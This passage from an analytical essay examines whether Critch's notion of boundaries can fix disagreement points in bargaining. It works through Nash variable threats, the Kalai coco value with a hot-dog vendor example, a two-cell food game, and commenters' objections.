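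The threat in the second row is hard to believe, though, because once the talks have failed, invading leaves the second cell with −1 instead of 0. Nash's model requires players who can commit to their threats in advance. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analyze a version without this commitment and get different results. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcement is much less of a problem.

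John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called threats "fixed" if the bargaining situation itself determines what the players get without an agreement, and "variable" if that outcome depends on retaliation they can commit to. Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote this distinction in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. In these terms, Critch wants boundaries to turn variable threats into fixed ones.

### A solution that needs no zero

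*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) presents a solution that doesn't require anyone to specify a disagreement point, and illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day, each vendor chooses between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

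| First vendor, second vendor | First earns | Second earns | Half the total | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | $120 | $40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | $240 | $200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | $600 | $80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | $300 | $100 | 200 | 100 |

The first vendor's earnings are half the total plus half the difference, and the second's are half the total minus half the difference. The game is therefore the sum of a cooperative game, in which both want the highest total, and a competitive game, in which one gains what the other loses. In the cooperative game, the best result is $340 for each vendor. In the competitive game, both choose the beach, and the first vendor gains $100 while the second loses $100. The cooperative-competitive or "coco" value is $340 + $100 = $440 for the first vendor and $340 − $100 = $240 for the second. To reach it,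 the first vendor works the beach alone, earns $600 and pays the second $160. Without an agreement, both would go to the beach and earn $400 in total instead of $680.

Adding a constant to one vendor's earnings adds the same constant to that vendor's value and changes nothing else, so the solution doesn't depend on where zero is set. But it does require a common unit for the vendors' payoffs. If we doubled only the first vendor's payoffs, which the expected-utility theorem permits, the totals and differences would change, which could lead to a different plan. Nash's product formula works without a common unit, but it requires a disagreement point, and the vNM axioms don't provide either one.

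The Kalais assume transferable utility, meaning that the players can pay each other and their utilities rise in proportion to money. Under this assumption, the variable-threat solutions of Nash, Selten and others all give the coco value. Critch objects that it runs into the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth replied in the comments that the players only need money, in amounts small enough for utility to be roughly linear. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubted that this holds in the games that matter most, where the stakes are too large. A cell's intact membrane is such a stake, since no payment in food helps the cell after its membrane ruptures.

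A player's coco value can also rise when it gains the ability to invade. Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms, one of which is that an extra strategy never lowers a player's value. They consider this natural because an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, to maximize the total they can achieve. But when the second cell learns to ruin the home site at a loss of 1 to itself, its share rises from 3 to 4.5 while the total stays at 10. Critch's proposal would prevent this gain by excluding the invasion from the threats that count. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for a version of the coco solution with "kinder" fallback points and presents the problem as open.

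### Are boundaries more fundamental than preferences?

Critch argues for treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because different observers can often agree on a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, but can only infer preferences from behavior. Two strangers might therefore agree on where a boundary is before either knows what the other wants, which would make the boundary a good starting point for a bargain.

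The advantage in measurement is smaller than this suggests. Measured infiltration depends on the modeller's choices, while we can infer the cell's penalty for rupture just from the risk at which it switches feeding sites.

A more serious difficulty is that bargaining depends on gains and losses, which bits don't measure. To know whether a fence protects the first cell's 4 units, we need to know how much an invasion would take from the first cell and how much the second would give up to carry it out. Both amounts depend on the cells' preferences. An observer who can locate a boundary without knowing these preferences still needs them to set a disagreement point from it.

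A perfect boundary in Critch's formal sense doesn't keep the fallback constant. Infiltration is zero as long as all outside influence on the cell's interior passes through its perceptions. The second cell can therefore eat all the sugar around the first cell's home and starve it with zero infiltration. To protect the 4 units, the boundary would have to enclose the feeding site as well as the cell, like the fence around a yard in Critch's first list of examples. Drawing that boundary would require deciding which sugar belongs to which cell.

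In *acausal normalcy*, Critch gives another argument for the importance of boundaries. Even if many civilizations could agree on one simple utility function, they would have to check that no group of them could merge and overthrow the agreement, which he considers a question about boundaries. This is a good reason to include boundaries in a theory of stable agreements. But whether a group would want to overthrow the agreement depends on its members' preferences, so the argument doesn't make boundaries prior to preferences.

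### Boundaries as a product of coordination

One commenter on Critch's formal definition argued that people adopt boundaries because they are an effective way to coordinate, and then mistake them for ends in themselves. The commenter compared this to people who find cars so useful for getting around that they never get out of them, and said that relying too much on boundaries leads to loneliness, which can cancel the benefits of coordination. The commenter would ask which boundaries suit our situation and goals, instead of taking the boundaries as given and asking how to coordinate.

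The objection has little force against a cell membrane, which exists whether or not anyone agrees to respect it. It is much stronger against Critch's second and third kinds of protection, because conventions and hypothetical agreements themselves result from coordination. If the parties bargained to reach the convention that sets the disagreement point, that earlier bargain needed a disagreement point too.

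Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Critch's post, described a hierarchy of bargains in which each failure moves the parties further from trade and closer to conflict. For the two cells, the last resort might be the invasion that leaves them with 0 and −1. Before it happens, they can bargain over whether to fight. Peace gives them 4 units in total, 5 more than fighting, and splitting that gain equally leaves them with 2.5 and 1.5. The first cell thus gives the second 1.5 units to be left alone. If they then bargain over the 10 units from this new fallback, they get 5.5 and 4.5, the same as if they had bargained directly from the invasion. The intermediate bargain therefore doesn't protect the first cell as long as the second can commit itself to invading and the cells can transfer food.

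The veil of ignorance gives only limited support for respecting the home site. Suppose each cell has an equal chance of having the site. If the cells respect it, their agreement gives them 7 and 3 units of food. If they allow the threat of invasion, and invading uses 1 unit, the agreement gives them 5.5 and 4.5. Both agreements average 5, so cells that care only about expected food are indifferent, while more cautious cells prefer to allow the threat because the outcomes vary less. Respect is better when talks sometimes fail, because failure then leaves an average of 2 units per cell, compared with −0.5 after an invasion.

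### Who decides which boundary counts?

The case for respecting boundaries also depends on how people describe them. In the 2026 post *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch considers hypothetical games named after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people coordinate without communicating. In these games, a very diverse population of intelligent beings tries to give the same answer to a moral question. For example, Critch expects "bad" to be the common answer to "Is stealing good or bad?", where stealing means taking something out of another being's boundary.

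One reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that a civilization that steals from outsiders would find it unnatural to ask whether stealing is good or bad, because the question combines stealing from the ingroup with stealing from the outgroup. Asked about each separately, that civilization would readily agree that the first is bad and the second is good. The answer therefore depends on whether the question draws a boundary around each individual or around each group.

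Another exchange about the post concerned a user who often discards a coding agent's work and starts a new agent. Critch replied that if the user took over the agent's output more than half the time, it would be strange to treat the program as a separate agent, and more natural to draw the boundary around the larger system. This is reasonable for software, but it has an awkward result for the two cells. A second cell that occasionally takes the first cell's food is stealing, while one that takes it at almost every step may just be part of a larger organism that includes them both.

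### The conjecture and the missing theorem

In his formal post, Critch offers a hypothesis that would answer some of these objections. He suggests that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge in fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems. He reasons that preferences are easier to agree on when they can be stated in concepts everyone shares, such as mutual information and causation. He calls this speculation but thinks "there's a theorem here".

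Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem. A proof would have to say which colonies it covers, because many living systems last by crossing each other's boundaries. Foxes and rabbits, for example, have coexisted for a very long time even though foxes don't respect the boundary of a rabbit's skin. Respect may be more likely among agents that meet repeatedly, can retaliate and gain from trade, but those conditions would then explain much of that respect, and game theorists already use them to explain cooperation without mentioning boundaries.

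There also appears to be no theorem that derives a disagreement point from a boundary, though a simple version is easy to prove if the separation is strong enough. If each party's payoff without an agreement depends only on its own actions, neither can lower the other's payoff, so each party's best threat is to do as well as possible by itself. The resulting pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, and nothing either party says during the talks changes it.

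But this version assumes separate payoffs, and zero infiltration doesn't imply them, since the cell can starve even when its membrane is intact. A fuller theorem would have to start from a transition mechanism and a division of the world into two agents and their surroundings. It would then have to derive how much each agent can still affect the other's payoff through food, space and everything else they share. It would also have to justify using that division instead of another, such as one that puts the feeding site inside the second cell's territory.
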